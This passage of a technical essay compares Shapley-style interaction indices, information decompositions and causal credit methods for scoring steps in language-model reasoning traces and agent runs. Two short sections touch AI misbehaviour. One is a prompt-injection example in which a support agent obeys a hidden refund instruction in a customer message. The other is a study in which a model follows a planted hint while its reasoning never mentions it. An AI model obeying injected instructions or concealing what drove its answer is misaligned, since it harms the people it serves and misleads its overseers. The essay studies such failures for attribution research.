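| {2, 3} | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1/6 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Sum of squared errors** | | **2/3** | **1/3** | **1/6** |

Faith-Shap necessarily has the smallest total error, because with three steps its fit weights all partial coalitions equally. The Shapley values alone do worst on {1}.

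### Why the scores disagree

For the pencil problem, the indices disagree only about the −1 that belongs to all three steps. None of them has a place for a three-step effect at order 2, so they divide it up:

| | Added to each pair | Added to each single step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | −1/2 | none | −3/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −1/3 | none | −1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/2 | +1/6 | −1 |

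The table omits the single-step scores for the Shapley interaction index, which are ordinary Shapley values. The redundancy between steps 2 and 3 lowers the score of each pair that includes step 1 from +1 by a third or a half, even though those pairs aren't redundant.

The Shapley interaction index and Faith-Shap always agree on pairs when there are three steps, but they differ in longer traces. Suppose a trace has ten steps and the answer needs all of them. The Shapley interaction index gives each of the 45 pairs 1/9, for a total of 5, although the whole trace is worth 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues object to this inflation, which grows with the number of steps needed. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/45, for a total of 1. Faith-Shap gives each pair about 0.055 and each single step about −0.145. These also total 1, but the single-step scores are negative even though adding a step never lowers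 a coalition's value.

Dhamdhere and colleagues make a similar complaint about single-step effects derived from the Shapley interaction index by subtracting half of each of a step's pair scores from its Shapley value. In their example, each of three features adds 1, and all three together add a further c. They give each feature's derived effect as 1 − c/3, but their formula gives 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is above 6. Faith-Shap also gives 1 − c/6, so it has the same problem.

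The indices can even give the same interaction different signs. Tsai and colleagues consider 11 people working on a task. One person alone earns nothing. A group of two or more earns 1 unit per person, minus 0.1 for each pair in the group because the two may not cooperate. For any two people, the Shapley-Taylor score is 0.1, the Shapley interaction index is 0, and Faith-Shap gives about −0.09.

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap disagree because they weight the smallest groups differently. With nobody else present, two people achieve much more together than separately, so the discrete derivative is 1.9. With one other person present it is −1.1, and with more than one it is −0.1. Shapley-Taylor gives the smallest groups the most weight, so the 1.9 dominates its score. Faith-Shap gives them little weight, so its score is close to the −0.1 found in most groups.

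This difference matters even more in long traces. For a pair in a trace of 144 steps, the approximate share of the weight on each range of contexts is as follows:

| Other steps present | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than a quarter | 25% | 44% | 16% |
| between a quarter and three quarters | 50% | 50% | 69% |
| more than three quarters | 25% | 6% | 16% |

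Shapley-Taylor therefore relies heavily on text with most of its sentences removed, which is a serious disadvantage for reasoning traces. The other two indices rely on such text less, but they also put most of their weight on traces with large gaps.

### What a reader may conclude

Sarpong and Commey argue that when two attribution methods disagree, the question of which is correct is usually a question of which axioms one prefers. The choice is easier if we know how the scores will be used.

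The Shapley interaction index is the most direct measure of how one step affects another's credit. A score of −1/2 for steps 2 and 3 means that including either step lowers the other's Shapley value by 1/2. The scores of pairs are not shares of the answer or of any other total.

Shapley-Taylor scores are shares of the total gain. In the pencil problem, single steps score zero because no step helps when the model has only the question and that step. The steps may still be important, and ranking them by these zeros would not show which to keep.

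Faith-Shap is the best choice for predicting the effect of removing several steps. Its individual scores are harder to interpret, because a step's score depends on how well the pair scores can represent the larger groups. Step 1 gets 1/6, the same as steps 2 and 3, although the answer always needs step 1. Its importance shows only in the positive scores of the two pairs that include it.

None of the indices reliably identifies effects that involve more than two steps. Suppose a trace states a number three times, and the model uses the correct value only if at least two of the statements are present. This is a majority rule, as in Gao's example. Compare it with two other traces of three steps:

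| | Shapley-Taylor: singles, pairs | Faith-Shap: singles, pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer needs any two of the three | 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0 |
| Answer needs all three | 0, 1/3 | −1/6, 1/2 |
| Each step adds a third | 1/3, 0 | 1/3, 0 |

Shapley-Taylor gives a majority rule, where any two of three steps are enough, the same scores as a rule that needs all three, while Faith-Shap gives it the same scores as three steps that don't interact. The pair scores in Faith-Shap and the Shapley interaction index are zero because two steps work together when the third is absent (+1) and replace each other when it is present (−1), and these effects cancel.

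Enouen and Liu (2025) prove a general version of this limit in *InstaSHAP*. Faith-Shap of order k is guaranteed to answer questions about a model correctly only if the model has no interactions among more than k features. Order 3 would solve the problem for three steps, but a 144-step trace has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples to score.

### Interactions between words

Most applications of these indices score the words a model reads. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied Shapley-Taylor to a network that rates the sentiment of film reviews. In "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed", negation appeared as an interaction, as it should, and accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the network's score. Testing every coalition of words would have taken too long, so they first picked the most influential words with a single-feature method and calculated interactions only among those. The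 same shortcut would be risky for reasoning steps. If we picked steps by their leave-one-out scores, we would drop steps 2 and 3 of the pencil problem and never test them as a pair.

Interaction indices can recover interactions that researchers have planted. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) trained a text classifier on invented words that determined a label alone, interchangeably or only together. It reports that the pairwise Shapley interaction index identified these roles with an F1 score of 0.901 out of 1, where F1 combines precision and recall.

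*Interpreting Arithmetic Reasoning in Large Language Models using Game-Theoretic Interactions* (Wen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant study for arithmetic. The researchers calculated Möbius coefficients for groups of words in arithmetic questions. They tested seven language models on handwritten problems, using 6 templates for one-operation questions and 29 for two-operation questions (Wen, 2025, slides). The value of a coalition of words is the cosine similarity between the internal state at a given layer from the full question and the one from the words in the coalition. They averaged the coefficients for groups of numbers, groups of operators, groups that combine the two, and groups of background words. They also compared groups of different sizes.

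Wen and colleagues attribute the models' ability on one-operation questions to interactions between numbers and operators and to interactions among many words. Models that were weak at these questions had stronger interactions among background words. For two-operation questions, Wen and colleagues emphasise interactions among the operators and among the numbers.

These results fit the idea that a model has to combine the numbers with the operation to calculate. But the value function measures how similar an internal state is to the one from the full question, so the full question scores 1 whether or not the model answers correctly. A large coefficient therefore shows that the words jointly shape the state, but we need other evidence to conclude that their interaction produces the correct answer. The study also doesn't measure how written reasoning steps interact, because its players are words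 in the question.

### Interactions between steps

No published study appears to have computed any of these three indices between the steps of a model's own reasoning trace, though several come close. We therefore don't know how large such scores usually are, how many pairs have a clear positive or negative score, or whether the three indices would agree in practice.

*Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* calculates the Shapley interaction index between groups of input text. In its story problems, the answer follows from a chain of statements that is part of the question and not written by the model. For longer chains, the strongest interaction is between the chain and the answer options, which makes sense because a model needs both to pick the right option.

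Halder and colleagues do study steps that a model wrote, but they compare each step with all the earlier steps together. Their method, SLIDER, generates new versions of a problem with different numbers and keeps only those whose solutions have the same number of steps. It uses each accepted version as the reference for the next, which varies the numbers more while preserving the reasoning structure. From these samples, they estimate how much of a step's information about the answer is redundant and how much is new or synergistic. They also count the repetitive steps in each trace.

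This should correctly identify step 3 of the pencil problem as repetitive, although it wouldn't show which earlier step it repeats. A discrete derivative gives a different result for the same comparison. If we treat steps 1 and 2 as one unit and step 3 as another, the derivative is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. Step 3 repeats information about the answer from step 2, but it can't produce the answer by itself, so the value function shows no interaction.

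The sentence-to-sentence scores that Bogdan and colleagues computed by blocking attention can't replace an interaction index either, because two steps can work together without one having influenced the other. Step 1 may have no effect on step 2, since the two calculations are independent, but they have a positive interaction for the answer. Step 2 probably has a strong effect on the wording of step 3, which copies its result, but steps 2 and 3 have a negative interaction for the answer.

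The closest parallel to a reasoning trace comes from robotics. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, divided a robot's movement into phases and treated each type of input in each phase as a player, so the camera image during the first phase is one player. To remove a player, they replaced that input, usually with an average, and let the robot carry on from wherever it ended up. They calculated discrete derivatives between earlier and later inputs across 30 tasks, with task success as the value.

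For pairs with a negative interaction, the later input contributed about 3.3 times as much when the earlier one was absent. A negative interaction implies some increase by definition, but the size of this one suggests substantial compensation. Kim and Park interpret a negative score as consistent with either redundancy or one input suppressing the other. They also state that their score does not approximate the Shapley interaction index, but the two should be closely related because both give equal weight to contexts of different sizes.

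They use a simpler calculation to test whether a later input makes up for the loss of an earlier one. They take the discrete derivative in only one context, with all the other inputs present, and reverse its sign. For reasoning steps, this would mean comparing the full trace with three shortened versions, two that lack one step each and one that lacks both. All four texts are close to what the model wrote. In the pencil problem, the derivative in this context is −1 for steps 2 and 3 and 0 for the other two pairs. An editor could tell from these values not to delete steps 2 and 3 together, but not that each depends on step 1.

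## What a single signed score cannot express

Readers usually take a positive pair score to mean synergy and a negative one to mean redundancy. This works if two steps interact in the same way whatever other steps are present, but if they interact in opposite ways in different contexts, the effects can cancel. For example, under the majority rule, where any two of three steps are enough to produce the answer, the Shapley interaction index gives every pair a score of 0.

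Scoring the triple as well doesn't restore the simple reading. Dhamdhere and colleagues calculate that the index gives the three members of a majority rule a joint score of −2, which they call non-intuitive. The score is negative only because the three pairs have Möbius coefficients of +1 each, which add up to 3, and the −2 brings that total down to 1, the value of the full trace.

A second problem is that when an index stops at pairs, any effect of three or more steps ends up in the scores of pairs or single steps.

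### Three-way parity

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) study an extreme case of this in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*. Suppose a model must decide whether the product of three numbers is negative, and each of three steps works out the sign of one number. The product is negative if an odd number of the factors are negative, a function called parity, or XOR. Knowing only two of the signs gives no information about the answer.

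In their theorem, the three inputs are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model computes parity perfectly. A random bit replaces each absent input, and a coalition's value is the model's average output. The value is therefore 1/2 for every coalition that lacks an input. If the parity of the actual inputs is 1, the full coalition has a value of 1, and the Möbius coefficients are:

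- each single input: 1/2 − 1/2 = 0
- each pair: 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 0
- the triple: 1 − 3/2 + 3/2 − 1/2 = 1/2

A pair's discrete derivative is 0 without the third input and 1/2 with it, so the Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/4, which matches the theorem.

The theorem also states that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair a score of zero. This is true only if the maximum order is at least three, so that the triple has a score of its own. At order two, efficiency rules it out, because the scores of single inputs and pairs have to add up to 1/2. The correct scores follow from the formulas of Dhamdhere and colleagues and of Tsai and colleagues:

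| Index | Each single input | Each pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, order 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | none |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 0 | 1/6 | none |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | −1/12 | 1/4 | none |
| Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap, order 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last row describes parity exactly. The theorem is therefore an argument against reporting only pairs, not against interaction indices as such.

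The sign also depends on the inputs. If their parity is 0, the full coalition has a value of 0, and every nonzero score in the table changes sign. A reader would then call the pairs redundant, although the model works the same way as before. Using the probability of the model's original answer as the value avoids this, because the full coalition then always has a value of 1.

Aghilar and colleagues write in their abstract that signed pair scores "fundamentally conflate" uniqueness, redundancy and synergy, but they describe their theorem as showing an exact failure on three-way parity, not a universal impossibility. They also expect the problem when all the interaction effects belong to groups of three or more. The pencil problem is outside this class because two of its pairs have coefficients of +1. Its pair scores still reflect these pair effects, although the three-step effect distorts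 them.

Their experiment with small neural networks trained on parity is harder to interpret. They report that their method recovers about 411 times as much interaction as the Shapley interaction index, but the theorem implies a ratio of 2 (1/2 to 1/4). They may have averaged signed scores over many inputs, which could explain the discrepancy because +1/4 and −1/4 would cancel.

### Smallest, standalone and largest gains

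Their method, Stochastic Hi-Fi, replaces the average with a profile of three numbers. For each feature, it finds the smallest gain from adding the feature to any context, the standalone gain from adding it to the empty coalition, and the largest gain in any context. It then defines

uniqueness = smallest gain

redundancy = standalone gain − smallest gain

synergy = largest gain − standalone gain.

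The three parts add up to the largest gain. Aghilar and colleagues measure gains as reductions in the model's loss, but we can use increases in v instead.

| Each step in this problem | Smallest, standalone, largest gain | Unique, redundant, synergistic |
|---|---|---|
| Answer needs both of two steps | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Either of two steps suffices | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Each of two steps adds half | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 0 |
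| Pencil problem, all three steps | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The profile distinguishes the three two-step problems, which have identical Shapley values. But all the steps of the pencil problem have the same profile, pure synergy. Steps 2 and 3 can replace each other only when step 1 is present, and the profile can't show this because neither step has a standalone gain to lose. The Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 at least distinguish step 1 from the other two.

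A version for pairs improves on a single signed score by giving each pair two scores. The pair's synergy is the largest positive discrete derivative across all contexts, and its redundancy is the size of the most negative one.

| Pair | Shapley interaction index | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil problem, steps 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pencil problem, steps 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
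| Pencil problem, steps 2 and 3 | −1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority rule, any pair | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Answer needs all three steps, any pair | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

This correctly identifies every pair in the pencil problem and reveals both effects in the majority rule. But it doesn't distinguish a pair that suffices from a pair that needs a third step (see the first and last rows).

Aghilar and colleagues also applied the profile to ten attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and tested all 1,024 coalitions. The task was to identify which of two named people receives something. One head had a standalone gain of −0.24 but a largest gain of 0.78, so testing it alone would have made it look harmful. When they extended the analysis to 26 heads, synergy rose for all ten original heads, in one case from 0.59 to 2.56. Part of the rise may come from the added contexts, since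 each one is another chance to find a larger gain.

Extremes are also sensitive to noise. A filler step in a ten-step trace might add nothing in any of its 512 contexts. But if we measure each gain with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.05, the largest measured gain will be around 0.15 and the smallest around −0.15, so the filler will appear to have some synergy and some redundancy. Most of these errors would cancel in a Shapley value.

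Aghilar and colleagues prove that if every coalition's value is accurate to within ε, uniqueness is accurate to within 2ε, and redundancy and synergy to within 4ε. For ten steps, values between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.05, their sampling bound guarantees this accuracy with 95% confidence from about 2,100 samples of each coalition. That is more than two million samples in total, and the redundancy and synergy scores could still be off by as much as 0.2.

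Long traces have far too many contexts to test them all, and skipping some introduces bias. It can only raise the smallest gain we find and lower the largest, so we overestimate uniqueness and underestimate synergy. Someone shortening a trace might then conclude that nothing can replace a step when an untested context contains its replacement, so the error in uniqueness isn't conservative for this use, although Aghilar and colleagues describe it that way. In the pencil problem, step 2 has a nonzero gain only in the context {1}, so it looks like filler if we never test that context.

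Redundancy seems to be the hardest part to recover. On synthetic data with known roles, estimates for single features had a mean correlation with the true values of 0.98 for uniqueness but only 0.19 for redundancy.

### Partial information decomposition

Information theory has a similar problem with signed scores. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces our uncertainty about another. A traditional measure, co-information, adds the mutual information that each of two sources has with a target, then subtracts the mutual information that the pair has with it. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains that this difference equals redundancy minus synergy, so the two can cancel when both are present.

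In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, Williams and Beer (2010) proposed partial information decomposition, which splits the total information from two sources into four nonnegative parts: what only the first source provides, what only the second provides, what both provide (redundancy), and what they provide only together (synergy). They measure redundancy by taking the smaller of the two sources' contributions for each possible outcome and averaging over the outcomes.

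Mutual information gives us only three quantities, one for each step and one for both together. These can't determine four parts, so the result depends on how we define one of the parts. Suppose the answer is A, B or C with equal probability. One step reveals whether it is A, and another reveals whether it is B. The second column of numbers uses the definition that Halder and colleagues adopt, in which a step's unique information is the least it could add to the other step, over all joint distributions that preserve each step's own relationship with the answer.

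| Part, in bits | Williams and Beer | Definition used by Halder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Unique to the first step | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Unique to the second step | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Synergistic | 0.33 | 0 |
| **Redundant minus synergistic** | **0.25** | **0.25** |

The definitions give the same signed difference but differ on whether the steps have any synergy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that the measure proposed by Williams and Beer doesn't fully capture redundancy, and notes that researchers have not agreed on a replacement.

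More sources make the problem worse. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) describes a decomposition without negative parts as surprisingly difficult even for three sources. The number of parts also grows, from 4 for two sources to 18 for three and 166 for four (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, 2026).

Goodall and colleagues applied the decomposition to student essays. They measured how much more probable a claim became when a language model could read one supporting premise, the other, or both. Across 325 claims with two premises each, redundancy averaged 0.63 bits per token and synergy averaged 0.32. For claims with three or four premises, they used only the signed difference.

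Decomposing the contributions of premises into synergy and redundancy is close to scoring reasoning steps by deletion. With two premises, synergy minus redundancy is the discrete derivative when the value is a log-probability. One way to separate the two terms is to define redundancy as the smaller of the premises' separate contributions. For two steps that each add half of the value, this rule gives a redundancy of 1/2 and a synergy of 1/2, although the steps don't interact at all. So a decomposition can avoid cancellation and still show interactions that don't exist.

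### SLIDER: repetition across many traces

SLIDER, the method of Halder and colleagues, applies partial information decomposition to written reasoning. They first define the decomposition for two consecutive steps. To detect repetition, they join all the earlier steps into one, so there are always only two sources. Once they have up to 50 versions of a problem and its reasoning with different numbers, the procedure is as follows:

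1. Convert the current step, the joined earlier steps and the final answer into vectors with a small embedding model.
2. Sort the vectors of each type into ten clusters and replace each vector with the label of its cluster.
3. Count how often each combination of three labels occurs across the versions.
4. Estimate the four parts of the information from these counts.

The repetition index of a step is

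redundant information − η × (the larger of the step's unique information and the synergistic information),

where η is a constant of at least 1. A positive index marks the step as repetitive.

Halder and colleagues tested the index on PRMBench, a benchmark that includes solutions with labelled redundant steps. The index classified 61.9% of steps correctly, compared with 51.6% for cosine similarity between the step and the earlier text and 48.4% for a measure of how much the step reduced a model's uncertainty about the next token. The gain of more than 10 points suggests that the decomposition detects something that similarity of wording misses, though the index still misclassified nearly four in ten steps.

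Sparse data may be one reason. Three variables with ten labels each have 1,000 possible combinations, and 50 versions can cover at most 50 of them. The number of clusters also matters, because changing it can change the sign of the index. When Halder and colleagues varied it for one problem, using 1,000 versions, the largest part stayed the same for each step. But one step in that trace begins "Wait, let me double-check" and calculates the same result by another route. With η = 1.25, the value they used for this problem, their estimates give that step an index of 0.15 with ten clusters and −0.01 with twenty, so it would no longer count as repetitive.

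Halder and colleagues also counted the repetitive steps in each trace, averaged the counts over groups of traces with similar lengths, and compared the averages with length in tokens. On GSM8K, the rank correlations were 0.95 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, 0.91 for QwQ-32B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because the averaging removes much of the variation between individual traces. Longer traces also tend to have more steps, so the count could rise even if the proportion of repetitive steps stayed the same.

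Even a perfect estimate would describe how well a step's text predicts the answer across many traces, not how removing the step from one trace would change the answer. A step that states the answer has high unique information even if the model's answer was fixed much earlier. Another model, usually GPT-4o-mini, writes the altered versions, and the original model never processes them. SLIDER would therefore give identical scores to the steps of a trace that two models both wrote, even if one model's answer depended on every step and the other's depended on none.

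## Steps that cause later steps

A common objection to Shapley values for reasoning steps is that they average over every order in which the steps could be added, although the model writes them in only one. The orders are only a way of averaging over coalitions, but averaging over all of them treats the steps as independent inputs, even though earlier steps cause later ones. In the pencil problem, three of the six orders add step 3 before step 2, although the model wrote step 3 only because it had already written step 2.

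Using only the written order, as forced answers do, gives steps 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0, 1 and 0, while their Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The written-order score measures how much closer the model got to an answer when it added each step to those before it. After step 1, the weak model still has two operations to do and can't answer, so step 1 scores 0 even though the answer always needs it. The Shapley value also counts orders in which step 1 comes later and completes the answer.

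The zero for step 1 also depends on the arbitrary order of the calculations. If the model had calculated 45 × 3 before 14 × 12, the credit would have gone to 14 × 12. The big advantage of using the written order is that every coalition is a prefix of the actual trace, so the model never has to read text with gaps in it.

### Direct and total effects

A step has a direct effect if the model uses its text when it answers. It has an indirect effect if it changes later steps that the model uses to answer. The total effect includes both. Changing a step while holding the later steps fixed measures its direct effect, and regenerating the later steps after the change measures its total effect.

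Suppose the model takes the number of pencils given out only from step 3, which copies the figure in step 2. We change step 2 to "45 × 3 = 125". If we leave step 3 unchanged, the model still answers 33, so step 2 has no direct effect on the answer. If we let the model rewrite step 3, it copies 125 and answers 43.

This choice also changes the Shapley values. In the table, step 1 is always present and an absent step 2 contains the figure 125.

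| What replaces an absent step 3 | Value with neither, 2, 3, both | Shapley values of 2 and 3 | Written-order scores of 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed text containing 125 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| text the model writes after step 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 |

So a step can score low when we delete it and high when we resample from it, and both scores can be correct.

Regeneration gives the setup step some credit even in the written order. Suppose the model, when it writes out the steps, gets each multiplication right 90% of the time and always gets the subtraction right. Its success rate is 0.81 from the question alone, 0.9 after a correct step 1, and 1 after a correct step 2. Steps 1, 2 and 3 then score 0.09, 0.10 and 0, so step 1 gets almost as much credit as step 2. The total is only 0.19 because the model can usually redo the work.

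Macar and colleagues applied this kind of score to a model that decided whether to interview job applicants. They averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions across similar sentences from many traces. Common sentences that strongly favoured a "no" included those that called the candidate overqualified.

They also used regeneration to measure an indirect effect. The prompts contained multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and the model gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. The researchers then removed the hint, kept the first i sentences of the trace, and sampled 100 continuations. Across 40 questions, the rate of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they kept more sentences. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise found that part of a hint's effect can pass through a trace that never mentions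 it. Many small indirect effects like these are easy to miss when we score sentences one at a time.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the user decide how much each order counts. If w(π) is the weight of order π, and the weights add up to 1, the score of step i is

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [ v(steps up to and including i in π) − v(steps before i in π) ].

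Weighting all orders of the steps equally gives the ordinary Shapley value. With any other weights, the resulting values still satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom, but generally not symmetry. The user can give weight only to orders in which known causes precede their effects, which favours root causes, or only to orders in which effects come first, which favours immediate causes.

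This method needs only partial causal knowledge. In the pencil problem, we may know only that step 3 copies step 2, so step 2 must come first, as it does in three of the six orders.

| Orders allowed | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all six | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| step 2 before step 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| step 3 before step 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| written order only | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is probably closest to how a reader would judge the trace, since it credits the setup and the calculation but not the copy. The justification is that one step caused the other, and the coalition values don't contain that information.

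The last row differs from the second only in requiring step 1 to come before step 2. Step 1's score falls from 2/3 to 0, although step 1 doesn't affect step 2. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) criticise asymmetric values for this instability. In their example, a network computes the parity of two independent bits, and each bit scores 1/4 when the output is 1. If we require the first bit to come before the second, the scores become 0 and 1/2, even though the causal link between the bits has zero strength.

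Written-order scores are still useful for finding out when a model has read enough. Frye and colleagues trained a network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second brain recordings with 178 time steps. When they allowed only time order, the scores fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. The time-ordered scores up to any point add up to the accuracy gained by reading that far. For a reasoning trace, they add up to the value of the trace so far minus v(∅), so a long run of zeros shows where the model could have stopped. The later steps could still be useful without the earlier ones, as in the recordings, where no part of the signal was systematically more informative than another.

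### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders but change the value function. They define v(S) as the average output when we set the features in S to their actual values and let the others respond. In the notation of causal inference, this is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ],

where "do" means that we set the values ourselves instead of observing them. If we observe that step 3 contains 135, we can infer that step 2 probably did too. If we insert 135 into step 3 ourselves, we learn nothing about step 2.

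For a reasoning trace, this provides the rule that rollouts lacked when the coalition S has gaps. We go through the trace from left to right, insert the original sentence for each step in S, and let the model write a new sentence for every other step. A new step 2 can still contradict the original step 3. It may also cover several steps at once, so that the original step 3 no longer fits after it.

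These scores can also separate direct from indirect effects. When we add a step to a coalition, the direct effect is how much the output changes if the distribution of the absent steps stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change once that distribution shifts in response to the added step. In the second row of the earlier table on replacing step 3, step 2's score of 1/2 is entirely indirect and step 3's score is entirely direct.

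Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts bicycle rentals. On one day in October and one in December, the temperature was about 13 °C and the predictions were similar. Shapley values that ignore causes attributed both predictions to the temperature. Asymmetric values attributed them mostly to the season, which influences temperature. Causal values attributed them to both season and temperature, so they could reflect that 13 °C is warm for December.

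Even so, a causal Shapley value doesn't show which step contains the calculation. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) argues that such values don't separate what a variable adds from what it inherits from its causes. Under the information measure discussed in that paper, an exact copy like step 3 would add nothing. But that measure wouldn't identify the calculation either, because step 2, the multiplication, also adds no information if the model always writes 135 after reading the question. The measure would credit steps where the model could have written something else, such as the choice of a method.

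In most applications, the causal knowledge is hard to get. *shapr* (2025), a software package that computes both kinds of score, requires the user to provide at least a partial causal order. For causal Shapley values, the user must also state whether features with no order among them share a hidden common cause. A trace is easier because its order is known and the model can generate the replacement sentences.

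### Shapley Flow

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, argue that any method that scores only the features has to choose between direct and indirect effects or split the credit between them. They score the links of a causal graph instead. Each link passes a feature's current value to whatever depends on it. Without that link, the recipient still uses the feature's old, baseline value.

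The algorithm activates links one path at a time from the source to the output, and credits any change in the output to every link on that path. It averages the credits over the different orders in which it could follow the branches. Suppose that in the pencil problem, the question leads to steps 1 and 2, step 2 leads to step 3, and the answer can use all three steps. There are two branches at the question and two at step 2, and so four equally likely orders. The average credits are:

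| Path | Credit |
|---|---|
| question → step 1 → answer | 1/2 |
| question → step 2 → answer | 1/4 |
| question → step 2 → step 3 → answer | 1/4 |

Adding up each step's outgoing links gives 1/2 for step 1, 1/2 for step 2 and 1/4 for step 3. These scores sum to more than 1 because step 3's credit is also counted in step 2's. Unlike the other methods, Shapley Flow shows that half of step 2's credit depends on the copy.

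Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on linear models, for which they could calculate the true effects. It was the only method they tested that recovered both the direct and indirect effects without error. This result supports the mathematics more than the method's practical use, since Shapley Flow requires a complete causal graph. For health survey data, they drew the graph themselves and called it an oversimplification.

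A 144-step trace has 10,296 possible links from an earlier step to a later one. One could estimate them with the sentence-to-sentence scores of Bogdan and colleagues, which measure how much one sentence changes the chance that something similar to a given later sentence appears. But these scores are based on rollouts, so they would suggest a link from step A to step C even if A affects C only through B. Attention suppression is better for finding direct links, but its results agree only weakly with those from rollouts.

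### Causal Agent Replay

Steps that cause later steps matter even more for AI agents, because one bad decision can determine everything that follows. *Causal Agent Replay* begins with a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. A developer who blames the step that issued the refund would miss the earlier decision that caused it.

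The method treats the run as a causal model. At each step, the agent draws an action from the language model's probabilities given everything so far, and a tool returns a result. At the end, a function scores the outcome from 0 to 1. The experimenter can redraw an action, force a different one, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from a given step on. Attribution relies mainly on redrawing actions. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a related method, CausalFlow, which replaces a step with a feasible alternative and checks whether the run then succeeds.

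To score step k, the method keeps the earlier steps, redraws step k, lets the agent continue many times, and compares the rate of bad outcomes with the actual run. But this also redraws every later step. Suppose a run failed because of step 2, where the agent goes wrong 30% of the time, and steps 1 and 3 are irrelevant. Redrawing step 2 lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.3. Redrawing step 1 lowers it by the same amount, even though step 1 is irrelevant, because the agent then redoes step 2. Redrawing step 3 leaves the rate at 1 because step 2 is kept.

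The point-of-commitment rule therefore selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval excluding zero. It correctly picks step 2, the last point at which a new decision could have saved the run.

The rule can't describe a failure that needs two mistakes. For such cases, *Causal Agent Replay* estimates Shapley values. A coalition is a set of steps held at the agent's actual actions, and its value is the failure rate when the agent redraws the other steps. The main test has three steps, and the run fails only if steps A and B both go wrong. The paper gives the total effect as 1 − q² = 0.91, so A and B each go wrong with probability q = 0.3.

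| Steps held at their actual, wrong actions | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| neither A nor B | 0.09 |
| A or B alone | 0.3 |
| both | 1 |

The exact Shapley values are ½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455 for each of A and B, and 0 for the third step. The method estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a sum of 0.909. The close match with the exact total of 0.91 is weak evidence, because efficiency makes the scores add up to the total effect apart from sampling error, so the equal split between A and B is a better test.

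The other scores do worse here. If A comes before B, redrawing A lowers the failure rate by 0.91 and redrawing B lowers it by 0.7, which adds up to 1.61. Under the point-of-commitment rule, B alone would get the blame. Using only the written order would give A a score of 0.21 and B a score of 0.7, although the failure depends equally on both steps.

All the tests with known answers use small artificial models, so they show that the calculations work but not that the method finds the cause of a real failure. The paper notes that the best language-model judges identify the right step only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark of agent failures, but it doesn't report its own method's accuracy there. The demonstrations use simulated tools because real actions, such as issuing a refund, can't be repeated hundreds of times. The method also measures only total effects. Isolating a direct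 effect would require using the same random draws in both versions of a run, which is difficult once their texts differ.

### Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) addresses reinforcement learning in which a reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. The method replaces the reward at each step with that action's Shapley value, so that early actions get credit immediately. These values add up to the actual return minus the return from a rerun in which a baseline policy chooses every action. To separate skill from luck, reruns use the same random draws as the actual run where possible.

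To evaluate a coalition, the method replaces some of the actions with ones drawn from the baseline policy and simulates the run again. An unreplaced action stays the same only if the agent is in the same state as in the original run; otherwise, the agent chooses again. Random events also stay the same as long as the state and action do, so the same luck affects both runs and cancels out.

Li and colleagues prove that the new rewards have the same optimal policy as the original ones. With a fixed baseline policy, this follows from efficiency, because the scores add up to the original return minus an amount the agent can't influence. Any other split with the same total would also preserve the optimal policy, so the guarantee doesn't show that the credit goes to the right actions.

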